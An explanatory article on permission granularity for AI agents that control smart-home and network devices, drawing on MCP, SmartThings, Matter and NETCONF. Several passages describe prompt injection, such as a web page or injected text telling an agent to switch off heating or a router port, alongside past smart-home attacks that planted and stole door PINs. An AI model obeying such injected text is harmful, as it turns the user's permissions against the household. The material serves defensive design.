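# Permission granularity for AI agents that read and change device and system state

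## What a permission on device or system state covers

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Much of what agents do is read or change the state of something, such as a thermostat, a folder, an operating-system setting, or a cloud database. Permissions determine which of these reads and changes an agent can make. Their granularity is the size of the smallest permission that can be granted separately, and that permission often covers much more than the task requires.

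Suppose someone tells an agent to keep the bedroom at 19 degrees tonight. The model receives the request along with descriptions of its tools, which are functions it can call. It produces a structured call containing a tool's name and the arguments "bedroom" and "19". The runtime, which is the software around the model, executes the tool. The tool sends a request to the API of the thermostat's maker (an API is an interface through which one program uses another) and attaches a token, a secret string that the API accepts as proof of permission. The API checks the token and forwards the command, and the thermostat changes its target temperature. The runtime then adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses the next step. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, trace the same loop through OpenClaw and similar open-source agents,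 which run in the user's own environment with access to files, accounts and sometimes smart-home devices.

The API receives only a token and a command, not the sentence about the bedroom. If the token is valid for the whole house, a command to unlock the front door will pass the same check as a command for the bedroom.

### Reading, writing and notification

A state item is one value that a device or system exposes, such as a thermostat's target temperature. A state interface is an API through which software can read state items, change them, or subscribe to notifications of changes. Designers of device interfaces have long kept these operations separate. W3C's *Web of Things (WoT) Thing Description 1.1*, a format for describing connected devices, defines a property as something that "exposes state" and gives it separate operations for reading, writing and observing. Observing a property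 delivers its new value after each change. Apple's *HMCharacteristic* documents the equivalent in HomeKit, Apple's smart-home framework. A characteristic is a single aspect of an accessory, such as a lamp's brightness, with separate calls to read it, write it and turn on its notifications.

Marking an item as writable does not determine who may write it. A W3C description is useful only to a caller that already has authorization, and W3C does not intend it to grant any. However, a device maker can use the description to assign a different scope to each operation. A scope is the named set of operations and resources for which a token is valid, so one token could cover reading the target temperature and another changing it. The format also has operations that read or write all of a device's properties at once, and a maker can also assign a single scope to those.

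Agents increasingly reach such interfaces through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for discovering and calling tools and reading data. An MCP server offers tools and resources. A resource is a piece of data, such as a file or a database schema, with its own address. Under Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026), part of the version of 28 July 2026, a client can list, read and subscribe to resources. Agents make changes through tools, which Model Context Protocol describes as "model-controlled", meaning that the model finds and calls them on its own. A server can label a tool read-only or destructive, but Model Context Protocol (2026) presents these labels as the server's description of its own tools, so they do not restrict what a tool can do. The specification recommends access controls on sensitive resources but does not require them, though a server may show each caller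 only the resources that the caller's scopes permit.

A caller can have the right to read an item without the right to be notified when it changes, or the reverse, though notification adds little for a caller that already reads the item every second. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an update notice contains only the address of the resource that changed, so the client has to read the resource again to learn the new value. According to *Subscriptions*, a page of documentation for MCP's official Python toolkit, any client can by default subscribe to any address, including one it cannot read. A client that does this learns that the resource exists and when it changes, but not what it contains. The page advises developers whose servers have many customers to keep sensitive addresses out of these notices or to narrow the subscriptions themselves.

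The timing of state changes can reveal a lot by itself. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder counted "traffic analysis" as a form of unauthorized release, in which an intruder infers some of the content from the pattern of use alone. If a thermostat's "away" setting changes at 8:10 and 17:40 every weekday, a subscriber who is notified of each change but never sees the value can guess within a week or two when the house is empty.

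A subscription also lasts longer than a read, which ends when the agent gets its answer. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a subscription runs until the client cancels it, the server ends it or the connection drops. The bedroom task ends at seven in the morning, but if nobody cancels the subscription, the agent keeps receiving thermostat updates all day. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a system to check every access for authority, and they distrusted designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A server that checks authority only when a subscription starts is relying on such a remembered result.

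A notification can also start an agent. The agents that Pirch and colleagues examined run in an endless loop and wait for events, which may be messages, scheduled triggers or calls from other services. In their outline of that loop, the model receives the event in place of a user's prompt. A change on a device can therefore start a chain of tool calls in the middle of the night without anyone having asked for it. This will probably become more common, because the Model Context Protocol working group on tasks and events plans a standard way for servers to call clients when something changes, so that clients no longer have to keep checking or hold a connection open.

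### The parts of a permission

A permission is a rule that lets a given caller perform a given operation on a given set of state items, possibly under conditions. For example, a permission might let an agent set the target temperature of the bedroom thermostat between 17 and 21 degrees, until 07:00, at most ten times. Saltzer and Schroeder already gave examples of such conditions, including a file that users can open only on weekdays between nine and four, one from which they can get only the average of its contents, and one that can be changed only if two users agree.

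Each part can be coarse on its own. The caller may be anyone who holds a token, the operation may be plain "access", which bundles reading, writing and notification, and the items may be everything in the home. Conditions are the easiest part to leave out, but without them the right to write the target temperature includes the right to set it to 30 degrees on an August afternoon. The minimum and maximum that a W3C description can give for a number don't help much here, because they define which values are valid for the device regardless of who is calling or when.

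### Excess authority and its opposite

Besides its read-only sensor readings, the thermostat in this example has four settings: target temperature, operating mode (heating or off), weekly schedule and away setting. An agent could be allowed to read each setting, write it or be notified when it changes, which makes twelve possible rights. To keep the bedroom at 19 degrees, the agent needs three of them. It has to write the target temperature. It also has to be notified when the target changes, because the weekly schedule may lower it at eleven, and to read the operating mode, because a target of 19 does nothing while the heating is off.

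G is the set of rights that the agent holds, and N is the set that the task needs. Excess authority is G minus N, the rights that the agent holds but the task does not need. The shortfall is N minus G, the rights that the task needs but the agent lacks. Some grants have both excess authority and a shortfall.

| Grant | Rights held | Excess | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every operation on the whole thermostat | 12 | 9 | 0 |
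| Reading only, on the whole thermostat | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Every operation on the target temperature | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Write and notify on target temperature, read on mode | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The nine excess rights in the top row include reading the schedule, which shows when the household gets up, and subscribing to the away setting. The read-only grant exposes both of those values despite looking cautious, and it leaves the agent unable to do the job. An agent with every right on the target temperature and none on the mode can fail without knowing it. It sets the target to 19, receives a report of success, and cannot find out that someone switched the heating off in April.

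This count is only a rough measure. One unneeded right over a door lock matters more than all nine on the thermostat, and rights that are harmless on their own can do harm together, as in the attack on Google's Gemini assistant through calendar invitations. The number of rights needed also depends on the interface. If change notices don't include the new value, as in MCP, the agent may be notified of its own write to the target. It must then read the target to tell its own change from the schedule's, so the same task needs four rights.

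Showing people every right and letting them tick boxes won't work either, because thirty devices like this thermostat would have 360 rights. Saltzer and Schroeder made ease of use one of their design principles because people will make errors when they must translate what they want into a very different language of rules.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or error can do. They added that it makes unintended interactions among privileged programs less likely and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research with more than a hundred contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues put least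 privilege first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

In practice, though, permissions tend to widen, and Saltzer and Schroeder's related principle of denying access by default helps explain why. They reasoned that a mistake in a system that lists what it allows tends to cause a refusal, which someone soon notices, while a mistake in a system that lists what it forbids tends to grant access, which may go unnoticed. Grants that are too narrow or too wide plausibly differ in the same way. A missing right that leaves a bedroom cold will draw a complaint, but unused rights won't, so whoever adjusts permissions in response to complaints will mostly widen them.

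A program can misuse even a tight grant when it also acts for a user. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this with what Hardy called a "nearly true story" from the timesharing company Tymshare. Staff there gave a compiler a licence to write files anywhere in its home directory so that it could keep a statistics file there. The same directory held the billing records. The compiler also let each user name a file for debugging output. When one user typed the name of the billing file, the operating system let the compiler open it because the licence covered it, and the billing information was lost. The compiler was a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and no way to indicate which one applied to which file.

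The compiler had access to a whole directory when it needed only one file, which was part of the problem. But Hardy pointed out that the statistics file also needed protection, and a user could have typed its name just as easily. Checking names did not work either, because some users might have good reason to send output to that directory, it held other sensitive files, and any new file would mean changing the compiler again. The last time he wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". His remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies one file and authorizes its holder to write to it. The compiler would hold one for its statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging output. In the bedroom case, the agent would get a reference that works only for that target temperature, and the tool would have no argument that could accept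 "front door".

### Why agents strain these arrangements

Ordinary permissions suit people and fixed programs. A caretaker with access to every thermostat in a building works slowly, could be fired for misusing that access, and will usually question an absurd instruction. A fixed program makes only the calls that its developer wrote into it, so someone can in principle read the code and list the permissions it needs. An agent's model chooses its calls while it runs, so the permissions it needs are unknown when the user grants access. Pirch and colleagues note that even a written skill, a description of how to do a task with the available tools, can lead to different calls depending on the model and the rest of its input. An administrator who wants the agent to succeed at whatever comes up will therefore grant broad permissions. Several research designs try to avoid this by working out the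 permissions for each task.

Asking the user each time helps only if the user is present. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. But its authorization is designed for someone to approve access in a browser, and according to its August 2026 roadmap, more and more callers are agents running in the cloud for people who aren't present.

An agent can also be steered by prompt injection, which is text that it reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. Suppose an agent checks a weather forecast to decide how much to heat a house, and the page contains a line telling assistants to turn the heating off. If the agent complies, whoever wrote that line has used the agent's permission to control heating they have no authority over. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) therefore treats injection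 as a variant of the confused deputy and a way around authorization, where others see mainly a weakness of the model. That seems right, so making the model better at resisting injection is only part of the answer.

Telling the model to ignore such lines is weak protection. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested put trusted and untrusted text into the same model input, so later text can override security guidance written there. The rule has to be applied by an enforcement point, a component outside the model that allows or refuses each call. Surapani and colleagues propose that it check every tool call, including reads, at the moment of the call. Such a component still cannot always determine why a call was made. For example, a command to set the bedroom to 18 degrees looks the same whether the idea came from the user or from the weather page. But the component can still enforce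 the permission's limits. If the permission confines the target to between 17 and 21 degrees until 07:00 and does not let the agent write the operating mode, the line on the weather page can at worst lead the agent to set the bedroom to 17 degrees.

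## SmartThings: permissions granted by device type

SmartThings is Samsung's smart-home platform. An earlier version let outside developers write small apps that ran in Samsung's cloud and controlled people's locks, lamps and alarms. A permission system was meant to limit each app to the access it needed. In 2016, Fernandes, Jung and Prakash compared those permissions with what 499 of the apps actually used, in *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications*. They found that more than half of the apps were over-privileged, meaning they had more access than they needed. They traced most of the excess to the platform's design, so careful developers' apps had it too.

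### What an app on a door lock received

SmartThings called its unit of permission a capability. It is a type of function that many devices can share, unlike Hardy's capability. It consists of attributes, which are the pieces of state an app can read, and commands, which change that state. The lock capability has one attribute, the lock's status, and two commands, lock and unlock. The battery capability has one attribute and no commands.

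Most devices had several capabilities. SmartThings' standard software for door locks that use the Z-Wave radio protocol had seven, including lock, battery and lockCodes, which sets the PINs that open the door. Each app declared the capabilities it wanted, and during installation SmartThings showed the user a list of devices in the home that had them to choose from. The list contained only devices, so the user never saw which capabilities the app had requested.

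An app that locks the front door at night needs only the lock command, but the smallest permission it can request is the lock capability, which also includes unlock. Fernandes and colleagues pointed out that unlock is the riskier command, because misusing it can let a burglar in, while misusing lock shuts the family out. Similarly, switching an oven off at random can spoil a meal, but switching it on can start a fire. They suggested grouping commands by risk, and *Tyche* (2018) took up the idea in a proposal for risk-based permissions. Such grouping is difficult because the same commands carry different risks on different devices. For example, switching off an alarm matters much more than switching off a lamp.

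A larger flaw was that an app's request determined only which devices appeared in the list, not what the app could do with the ones the user selected. A battery monitor, for example, requested only the battery capability, but once the user ticked the front-door lock, the app received all seven of the lock's capabilities and could unlock the door and set a new PIN. In practice, the smallest permission a user could grant was a whole device, even though SmartThings divided devices into finer capabilities.

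The software for each device also reported changes as events, and an app with any access to a device could subscribe to all of its events. When someone programmed a new PIN into the Z-Wave lock, the resulting event contained that PIN in plain text. The battery monitor could therefore collect door codes without sending the lock any commands.

An app could even subscribe to a device it had no access to, provided it knew the device's 128-bit identifier. The identifier was impractical to guess, but every app with access to the device could read it and share it, so it served as an access token without being kept secret. SmartThings also didn't restrict which apps could raise events. Any app could report that a smoke detector had detected smoke, and SmartThings would deliver the report as if it came from the detector. Permissions for reading, writing and notification don't cover this, because the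 app misleads the detector's subscribers without changing anything on the detector.

### How the researchers counted

The apps ran on Samsung's servers, where outsiders could not observe them, so Fernandes and colleagues worked from source code. In July 2015 they downloaded 499 of the 521 apps in the store, along with the software for all 132 supported device types. To learn exactly what each of the 64 capabilities contained, they generated a dummy device for each one and queried SmartThings' own compilation system about it. They found 93 commands and 85 attributes, but the documentation listed only 66 commands and 60 attributes, so a developer who had read all of it would still not have known everything the capabilities granted.

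Their tool then went through each app's code without running it (static analysis) and listed the commands and attributes that the app used. They checked 33 ambiguous cases by hand, mostly apps that assembled the name of a command while running. Two separate counts came out of this:

- In 276 apps (55%), the capabilities that the app had requested included commands or attributes that it never used. The automatic locker with its spare unlock command belongs here.
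- 213 apps (42.7%, which the paper rounds to 42% in one place and 43% in another) received whole capabilities that they had neither requested nor used. The battery monitor that can set PINs belongs here.

One app can fall into both groups, so the two percentages cannot be added to get 98% of apps. The second count depends on which devices people own, because a lock with more functions gives an app more access than it needs. The researchers could not try every combination of devices, so they assumed devices with the fewest capabilities, which makes 213 a lower bound.

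The 55% figure counts all unused rights equally. An app that locks and unlocks a door but never reads its status is over-privileged by this measure, and so is one that holds an unlock command it doesn't need. The figure is therefore good evidence that the bundles matched the apps' needs poorly, but weaker evidence of how many apps were dangerous.

### Platform faults and developer faults

Felt and colleagues, whom Fernandes and colleagues cite, had earlier found that a third of 940 Android apps were over-privileged, with developer confusion a main factor. SmartThings developers had much less control over the privileges their apps received. Nobody could write a battery monitor that received only the battery capability, so the platform's design caused the 213 cases. It probably caused most of the 276 too, since developers had no smaller unit to request, although that count would also include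 apps whose developers requested a capability for no reason.

Developers also came to rely on the excess access. In 68 apps (13.6%), the code used commands or attributes from capabilities the app had never requested. One app that wakes people with slowly brightening lamps also changed the colour of lamps that supported it. Another, which played music when a door opened, controlled the speaker's power without requesting the switch capability. Its developer had an understandable reason to omit the request, which would have shown the user the same device-selection screen twice. Narrowing a platform's permissions later will break apps like these, and the researchers warned that SmartThings could end up having to support over-privilege as a feature.

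Developers made different kinds of mistakes. The maker of one popular Android app for controlling SmartThings devices left the app's secret credentials in its code. Some SmartThings apps that accepted web requests ran whatever command a request named.

The four demonstration attacks combined these weaknesses:

- **Planting a PIN.** The researchers used the exposed credentials, and a link that a victim would have to click, to obtain a token for the Android app's SmartThings counterpart. That app was built to lock and unlock doors. They sent it the command for setting a PIN instead, and the door lock accepted a new code. An intruder with a PIN can come back even after someone has fixed the app.
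- **Stealing a PIN.** A working battery monitor subscribed to the lock's events, picked out a newly programmed PIN and sent it away by text message.
- **Ending vacation mode.** An app with no capabilities falsely announced that the home's mode had changed, and another app stopped switching the lights to make the house look occupied.
- **Faking an alarm.** An app with no access to the siren raised a false carbon monoxide event, and a legitimate alarm app sounded the siren in response.

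The false alarm is another confused deputy problem. The alarm app was authorized to control the siren but could not check where the event came from.

Only the battery monitor needed the user to select a lock, so the researchers surveyed 22 SmartThings owners about installing such an app. Seventeen were interested in installing it and 20 would have let it monitor the door lock, but only three realized that it could send out the door's access codes. All 22 said they would be upset if it did. The sample is small and the installation was hypothetical, but these were enthusiasts, and 12 had more than six years of professional programming experience, so I don't expect ordinary households to notice the risk more often.

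### What the current scopes divide

SmartThings has since retired that platform, setting 31 December 2022 as the shutdown date for the old apps, which developers had written in the language Groovy. In *The End of Groovy Has Arrived*, the company described the change as a move to a modern web API, with new device software called Edge drivers. By 2026 SmartThings counted more than 460 million registered users.

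An outside program now needs a token with scopes. SmartThings' *API Access App Setup* describes three parts to each scope: a type of access, a type of resource and a filter, which is either one particular resource or an asterisk for all of them. For devices, `r` allows reading and `x` allows sending commands, while `w`, for write, covers only renaming and deleting devices. A token without `w` can therefore still open a door if it has `x` for that device.

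SmartThings has no separate permission scope for event notifications. According to SmartThings' *Subscribe to Events*, a program that can read a device can also subscribe to it, and by default the subscription covers every attribute. A developer can narrow a subscription to a single value, such as a switch turning on, but the program still needs permission to read the whole device. A single subscription to every door sensor in a home requires permission to read all the devices there, not just the sensors. That subscription also covers door sensors the household adds later.

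| App on a door lock | What it needs | What it held in 2016 | Smallest permission today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery monitor | Read the battery level | All commands, attributes and events | Read and subscribe to all attributes |
| Automatic locker | Send the lock command | All commands, attributes and events | Send all commands |

With the split between `r` and `x`, the battery monitor can be given read access alone, so it can no longer unlock the door or set a PIN, though it can still track when the door opens. The split does little to limit the automatic locker, because SmartThings lists no scope for a single capability or command. A program that is allowed to lock the door can therefore also unlock it and create a PIN. According to SmartThings' *Control Devices*, every command for a device goes to the same address, and one request can contain commands for several capabilities. The example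 lock in *Device Basics* still combines lock, lockCodes, battery and refresh. In the forum thread *Correct Z-Wave Lock API Command*, a user reports setting a door code through the same general address.

The scope format could allow finer permissions. One scope on the current list covers a single attribute, whether the home's security system is armed. In *Device API*, a preview specification that jimmyjames posted on GitHub in 2018, a status request could return filtered results to a caller with permission for only some of a device's capabilities. No scope on the current list grants such a permission.

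Most of the flaws in events are gone. Knowing a device's identifier is no longer enough to subscribe to its events, because the token must also have read access. Changing a home's mode, which the vacation attack did without any permission, now requires its own scope. According to SmartThings' *Receive Webhook Events*, SmartThings also signs the events it sends so that the recipient can check their origin.

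The evidence on PINs is weaker. SmartThings announced in *Capability lockCodes (update)* that it was removing the codes from events and storage, leaving slot numbers and names. A forum user in *Marking old architecture topics?* dated that plan to 2015, when Fernandes and colleagues were still capturing PINs from events. Another user later queried a lock's status and reported getting slot numbers and names. This suggests SmartThings carried out the plan, but it is one person's test on one lock.

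### From fixed apps to agents

The headline percentages depend on all 499 apps being fixed programs. An agent's code typically contains a general tool that takes a device, a capability and a command as arguments, so static analysis would conclude that the agent uses every available command. It would find no excess authority even in an agent that controls the whole house, because the agent's task isn't in its code. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) adds that an agent has no developer who could set its access policy in advance, only a user who types a request and may know nothing about security.

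The findings about the platform itself do apply to agents, since a token gives the same rights to any program that holds it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes agents as working through access controls designed for users and services, and SmartThings is an example. A community-built server, *SmartThings MCP*, gives agents tools for running scenes (saved combinations of device settings) and creating subscriptions, all with one personal access token whose scopes the user chooses. According to SmartThings' *Authorization and Permissions*, such a token now expires after 24 hours, but one created before 30 December 2024 may last up to 50 years.

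Reliance on spare permissions is likely to get worse with agents. Developers deliberately wrote the code in those 68 apps, whereas an agent that can look up a device's commands may find and use an extra one on its own. Narrow interfaces also deter agent developers. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) did not use the limited interface that Home Assistant, another smart-home platform, offers to language models, because that interface excluded administrative tasks.

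Of these attacks, the planted PIN is closest to how an agent normally works. It succeeded because an app turned outside text into a command without checking it. SmartThings responded by having its staff review apps to make sure none executed command names taken from web requests. Reviewers can't apply that rule to an agent, because its job is to turn text into commands, and with prompt injection the text may come from a stranger. The builder of an automatic door locker can still write a tool that sends only the lock command and has no argument for choosing another. This protects the door as long as the agent has no other way to use the token, which can still unlock the door and set a PIN.

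## Matter and NETCONF: access rules written into device standards

Matter is a smart-home standard that lets one maker's app or speaker control another maker's lamps and locks. NETCONF, the Network Configuration Protocol, lets software configure routers and switches. In both, the device holds the access rules and checks each request against them, whereas SmartThings checks a token. On a Matter lock, an administrator can let a program lock and unlock the door without letting it set a PIN, a distinction SmartThings scopes cannot make. NETCONF allows much narrower grants, down to one text field on one router port, but these are harder to write correctly.

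### How Matter describes a device

The Matter Handbook's *Device Data Model* presents a device as a hierarchy. A node is a unit with its own network address that a user sees as one thing, such as a lamp. It has endpoints, each with its own set of features, so a power strip can have one endpoint per socket. Endpoints contain clusters, which group related functions such as switching on and off. Clusters contain attributes, commands and events. An attribute is a state item, such as a lamp's brightness, and a command is an action, such as locking a door. An event is a timestamped record of a past change, which a controller that was offline at the time may still be able to retrieve later.

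Each node keeps an access control list. According to the *Access Control Guide* in Matter's software development kit, each entry has four main fields. The privilege is the level of access. The authentication mode is how callers identify themselves, either individually by certificate (called CASE) or as members of a group. The subjects are the callers, and the targets are the parts of the node that the entry covers. A target can be a cluster, an endpoint, or one cluster on one endpoint. Each entry belongs to one fabric, a network of devices and controllers that an ecosystem such as Apple Home manages together.

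matc, an open-source Matter library, gives short definitions of the privileges. View allows reading and observing. Operate adds the device's primary function, Manage adds lasting changes to its configuration, and Administer adds control of the access control list itself. A fifth level, Proxy View, is provisional, and the development kit does not support it yet. Each level includes the ones below it, so nobody can operate a lamp without also being able to read its state.

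Each cluster's definition sets the minimum privilege for every read, write and command. The defaults are View for reads and Operate for writes and commands, but a definition can require more. Matter.js, an open-source implementation that reproduces text from the Matter 1.5.1 specification, gives the example of a fan. On a household fan, Operate may be enough both to choose a speed setting and to configure how fast the fan turns at each setting. The standard for an industrial fan may require Manage to configure those speeds.

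### One entry or two

Suppose a ceiling light has a lamp on endpoint 1 and an occupancy sensor on endpoint 2. An agent's controller, with node ID 7001, should see whether the room is occupied and switch the lamp. One entry is enough, but it gives the same privilege on both targets:

| Field | Combined entry | Sensor entry | Lamp entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Operate | View | Operate |
| Authentication mode | CASE | CASE | CASE |
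| Subjects | 7001 | 7001 | 7001 |
| Targets | On/Off on endpoint 1; Occupancy Sensing on endpoint 2 | Occupancy Sensing on endpoint 2 | On/Off on endpoint 1 |

The combined entry works because Operate includes View, but it grants more access to the sensor than is needed. This matters little here because a sensor mostly just reports, but it would matter if endpoint 2 were a heater. Separate entries for the sensor and the lamp avoid the extra access.

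They also use up space. According to the guide, a device has to support only three entries per fabric, with four subjects and three targets in each. On a device with the minimum capacity, the administrator's entry takes one place and the sensor and lamp entries take the other two, which leaves no room for a second agent that needs different rights. A household could make room by merging entries, but that would give someone more access than they need.

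Blank fields can also grant too much access. A device refuses any request that no entry permits, the safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. But within an entry, an empty target field grants access to the whole node, and an empty subject field grants access to every caller that uses the entry's authentication mode.

The list is also awkward to change. The development kit's tools cannot add or remove a single entry, so an administrator has to rewrite the whole list. The write may take several messages, and the device applies changes as they arrive. The guide therefore tells administrators to put their own entry first, because they may otherwise lose access halfway through. This process is tolerable for setting up a lamp once, but poorly suited to an agent whose rights should change with every task.

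### Locking without unlocking

Connectivity Standards Alliance (2021), the body behind Matter, publishes a machine-readable definition of the Door Lock cluster. Revision 7 of that definition requires these privileges:

| Operation on the lock | Minimum privilege |
|---|---|
| Read whether the door is locked or open | View |
| Lock, unlock, or unlock for a set time | Operate |
| Change the relock time, operating mode or sound volume | Manage |
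| Read or set PINs, users and access schedules | Administer |

In Matter, a controller cannot get permission to lock a door without also getting permission to unlock it. Both commands require the Operate privilege, and the smallest target an access control entry can specify is the cluster that contains them.

Matter's bundle of permissions is still much better than SmartThings's. Creating a PIN requires the Administer privilege, so an attacker who hijacks an agent with only Operate could not create one the way Fernandes and colleagues did on SmartThings.

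A PIN requirement does not separate permission to lock from permission to unlock either. Some locks can require a PIN with each remote command, but in the Matter 1.5.1 text that Matter.js reproduces, the requirement applies to both commands, so an agent that has the PIN to lock a door can also unlock it.

The Alliance could separate them by raising the privilege for unlocking to Manage. Every phone app that opens the door would then need Manage too, and could change the lock's settings with it. Any system of ordered levels has this weakness. For any cluster, an administrator can choose only among four bundles of rights, each including the one before it, so separating two rights at the same level means moving one to another level and bundling it with the rights there.

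Matter can block a single command on what the specification calls a managed device, where a restriction list can prohibit particular attributes, commands or events. The feature is meant for equipment such as a home router that an internet provider manages for a customer. The device's vendor or service provider maintains the restrictions with the user's involvement, and the specification limits where vendors may use them. The restrictions apply to a whole fabric, so blocking the unlock command for an agent would block it for every phone on the same fabric. To block only the agent, a household would have to put it on its own fabric and have a lock whose maker supported this setup.

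Keeping a door locked at night may not require an agent. Some locks have an attribute that sets the number of seconds after which they relock themselves. An administrator can set it once and give the agent only the View privilege, or no access. The door will then also relock during the day, which some households will find annoying.

### Who writes the entries

Only an administrator of a fabric can write its access control entries, and in many homes the administrator is software from a company such as Apple. In Apple Developer Forums' *Matter controller permissions after device commissioning*, a developer was building a display unit that needed View and Operate privileges to control the other devices in an Apple Home. An Apple engineer replied that HomeKit had no mechanism for granting them, and that he expected most ecosystems to reserve controller access for their own devices. The thread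 dates from around iOS 18.0.1, so Apple may have changed this since.

In the alternative he described, the newcomer sets up its own ecosystem and the user adds each device to it again. Whoever adds a Matter device to a fabric normally chooses its first administrator, and the device automatically gives that administrator access to everything on it. A developer who wanted two modest privileges can therefore end up with the right to set PINs. The access control list could express the narrower grant, but the user has no screen for making it.

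Matter 1.6, released in June 2026, makes it easier to share devices but does not obviously narrow the access being shared. Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control* describes a Joint Fabric, on which several controllers administer one network and can all reach any device that joins it. People therefore don't have to set up the same lamp separately for each controller. However, an agent's controller that joined as a co-administrator would have far more access than it needs to switch that lamp on or off.

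The same release lets a controller send a thermostat a time-limited suggestion to use one of its presets, instead of changing the setting directly. The thermostat checks the suggestion against the user's preferences, recent manual changes and current conditions, and reports a reason if it declines. An access control entry has no field for a temperature range or an end time, so suggestions could supply some of the conditions that the bedroom task needs. They restrict an agent only if it cannot also send ordinary commands.

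### Rules on single nodes in NETCONF

NETCONF equipment describes its state in YANG, a data modeling language that arranges settings and measurements in a tree. In the standard model for network interfaces, the top node, `interfaces`, contains a list with one item per interface. Each item has nodes such as `description`, which is free text, `enabled`, which turns the interface on or off, and `statistics`, which holds traffic and error counters. The path `/interfaces/interface[name='eth3']/description` identifies one text field on one interface. YANG models can also define operations that clients can call, such as a restart, and notifications that clients can receive.

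NETCONF has no standard way to limit what each user can see or do in this tree. *Network Configuration Access Control Model* (Bierman and Bjorklund, 2018), also known as RFC 8341, defines one. Administrators put users into groups and write ordered lists of rules for those groups. In IP Infusion's network software, according to the company's *NetConf Access Control Model User Guide*, a rule can apply to a module (a whole YANG model), a protocol operation, a data node or a notification. The rule permits or denies the kinds of access it lists, which can be create, read, update, delete or exec (calling an operation). A path in a rule covers the node it names and everything below it, and a path that leaves out the interface's name covers all interfaces.

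For each request, the server goes through the rule lists for the user's groups in order and applies the first rule that matches. A broad permit placed above a narrow deny therefore overrides the deny. If no rule matches, the defaults permit reading and calling operations but deny writing. The server also refuses access to nodes and operations that the writer of a YANG model has marked as sensitive, including the access rules themselves, unless a rule permits it.

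An agent called linkbot watches a router's error counters, receives an alarm when a link fails, and notes the fault in the description of interface eth3. Three rules seem to cover these tasks. In the rules, `link-alarm` stands for the alarm notification's name in the vendor's model.

| Order | What the rule covers | Access | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `/interfaces/interface/statistics` | read | permit |
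| 2 | The notification `link-alarm` | read | permit |
| 3 | `/interfaces/interface[name='eth3']/description` | create, update | permit |

Rule 3 includes create because adding a description to an interface that has none counts as creating a node. If linkbot follows an injected instruction to switch eth3 off, no rule matches, so the router applies the default for writing and refuses. An attacker can change at most one piece of text through these rules, the description. Even that deserves some care, because another agent may later read the description and follow any instructions in it.

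Rules 1 and 2, however, have no effect under the standard defaults, because Linkbot could already read the counters and nearly everything else on the router. To limit what it can read, the administrator has to add a final rule that denies all other reading, or change the default for reading, which affects other users too.

When a user cannot read a node, the server leaves out that node and everything beneath it. Linkbot has no permission to read `interfaces`, so the reply would omit the counters even though rule 1 permits them. The administrator can widen rule 1 to all of `interfaces`, but this also exposes every interface's settings. The administrator can instead widen rule 1 and put rules before it that deny access to the unwanted parts. If a software update then adds nodes under `interfaces`, linkbot can read them until someone writes another denial.

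Operations also need explicit rules, because by default linkbot can call any operation that the data model's writer did not mark as sensitive. Limiting it to reading, editing and subscribing takes three more permit rules, and one final rule can then deny everything else. An agent that edits one text field on a simple router therefore needs seven rules in total.

RFC 8341 provides a recovery user in case someone gets the access rules wrong. According to YumaWorks' *Access Control*, the documentation of a NETCONF server, this user is exempt from the rules even while the server enforces them for others. YumaWorks advises having at least one such account to repair a broken configuration and not using it for normal work. An agent that logs in with this account is not limited by the RFC 8341 rules.

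### Subscription as reading, or as a right of its own

Matter treats subscription as a form of reading. A controller with View on a lock can check whether the door is open and can subscribe to learn as soon as someone comes home. An administrator cannot grant the two permissions separately. A forum answer in Nordic DevZone's *studying Matter* calls subscription a general mechanism that works for many attributes and events across clusters.

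RFC 8341 has separate rules for notifications but still classes receiving one as a read operation. An administrator can let linkbot receive link alarms while hiding the interface settings, or the reverse. The server checks the rules before sending each notification, so withdrawing permission stops the alarms even on an open subscription. This meets Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement that every access be checked. But the server drops forbidden notifications without telling the subscriber, so an agent that receives no alarms may conclude that every link is fine.

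A rule on a notification type also covers every interface that can raise it. But if the YANG model attaches the notification to the individual interface, a rule can use the path to let linkbot receive notifications for eth3 only. Whoever writes the model decides where to attach the notification, often years before anyone writes a rule.

Fotiou, Siris and Polyzos (2025), in *Access control for Data Spaces*, make subscription a separate right. Their system shares data from connected devices between organizations, and a policy has only three parts: a consumer, an operation (Read, Write or Subscribe) and a web address. The address can stand for a type of object, one object or one attribute. If *P* is the set of policies, the decision is:

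*Decide(c, o, u)* is true if *P* contains a policy *(c, o, v)* in which *v* equals *u* or contains it.

Permission on a type covers every object of that type, and permission on an object covers all its attributes. Permission to read "smart lamp" therefore covers the colour of every lamp, presumably including lamps that the owner adds later. Linkbot would need three policies, one to read the counters, one to subscribe to the link's status and one to write the description. The system refuses everything else, so there is no default to correct. Because policies can only permit, their order does not matter, but the owner cannot write an exception. To share every lamp except the one in the bedroom, the owner has to list all the others.

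The system also cancels a subscription when the consumer loses the right to it. Cancellation takes longer in a version where each data owner issues signed credentials, because the component that makes decisions receives revocations only when it next downloads the owner's revocation list. Revoking a credential also removes every right in it, so the owner must issue a new credential to change one right. Fotiou and colleagues built a prototype for smart-building data from two companies, in which a proxy in front of the data store enforces the access rules. Unlike rules on the device, the proxy does not protect against a caller who reaches the lamp by another route.

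### Precision and upkeep

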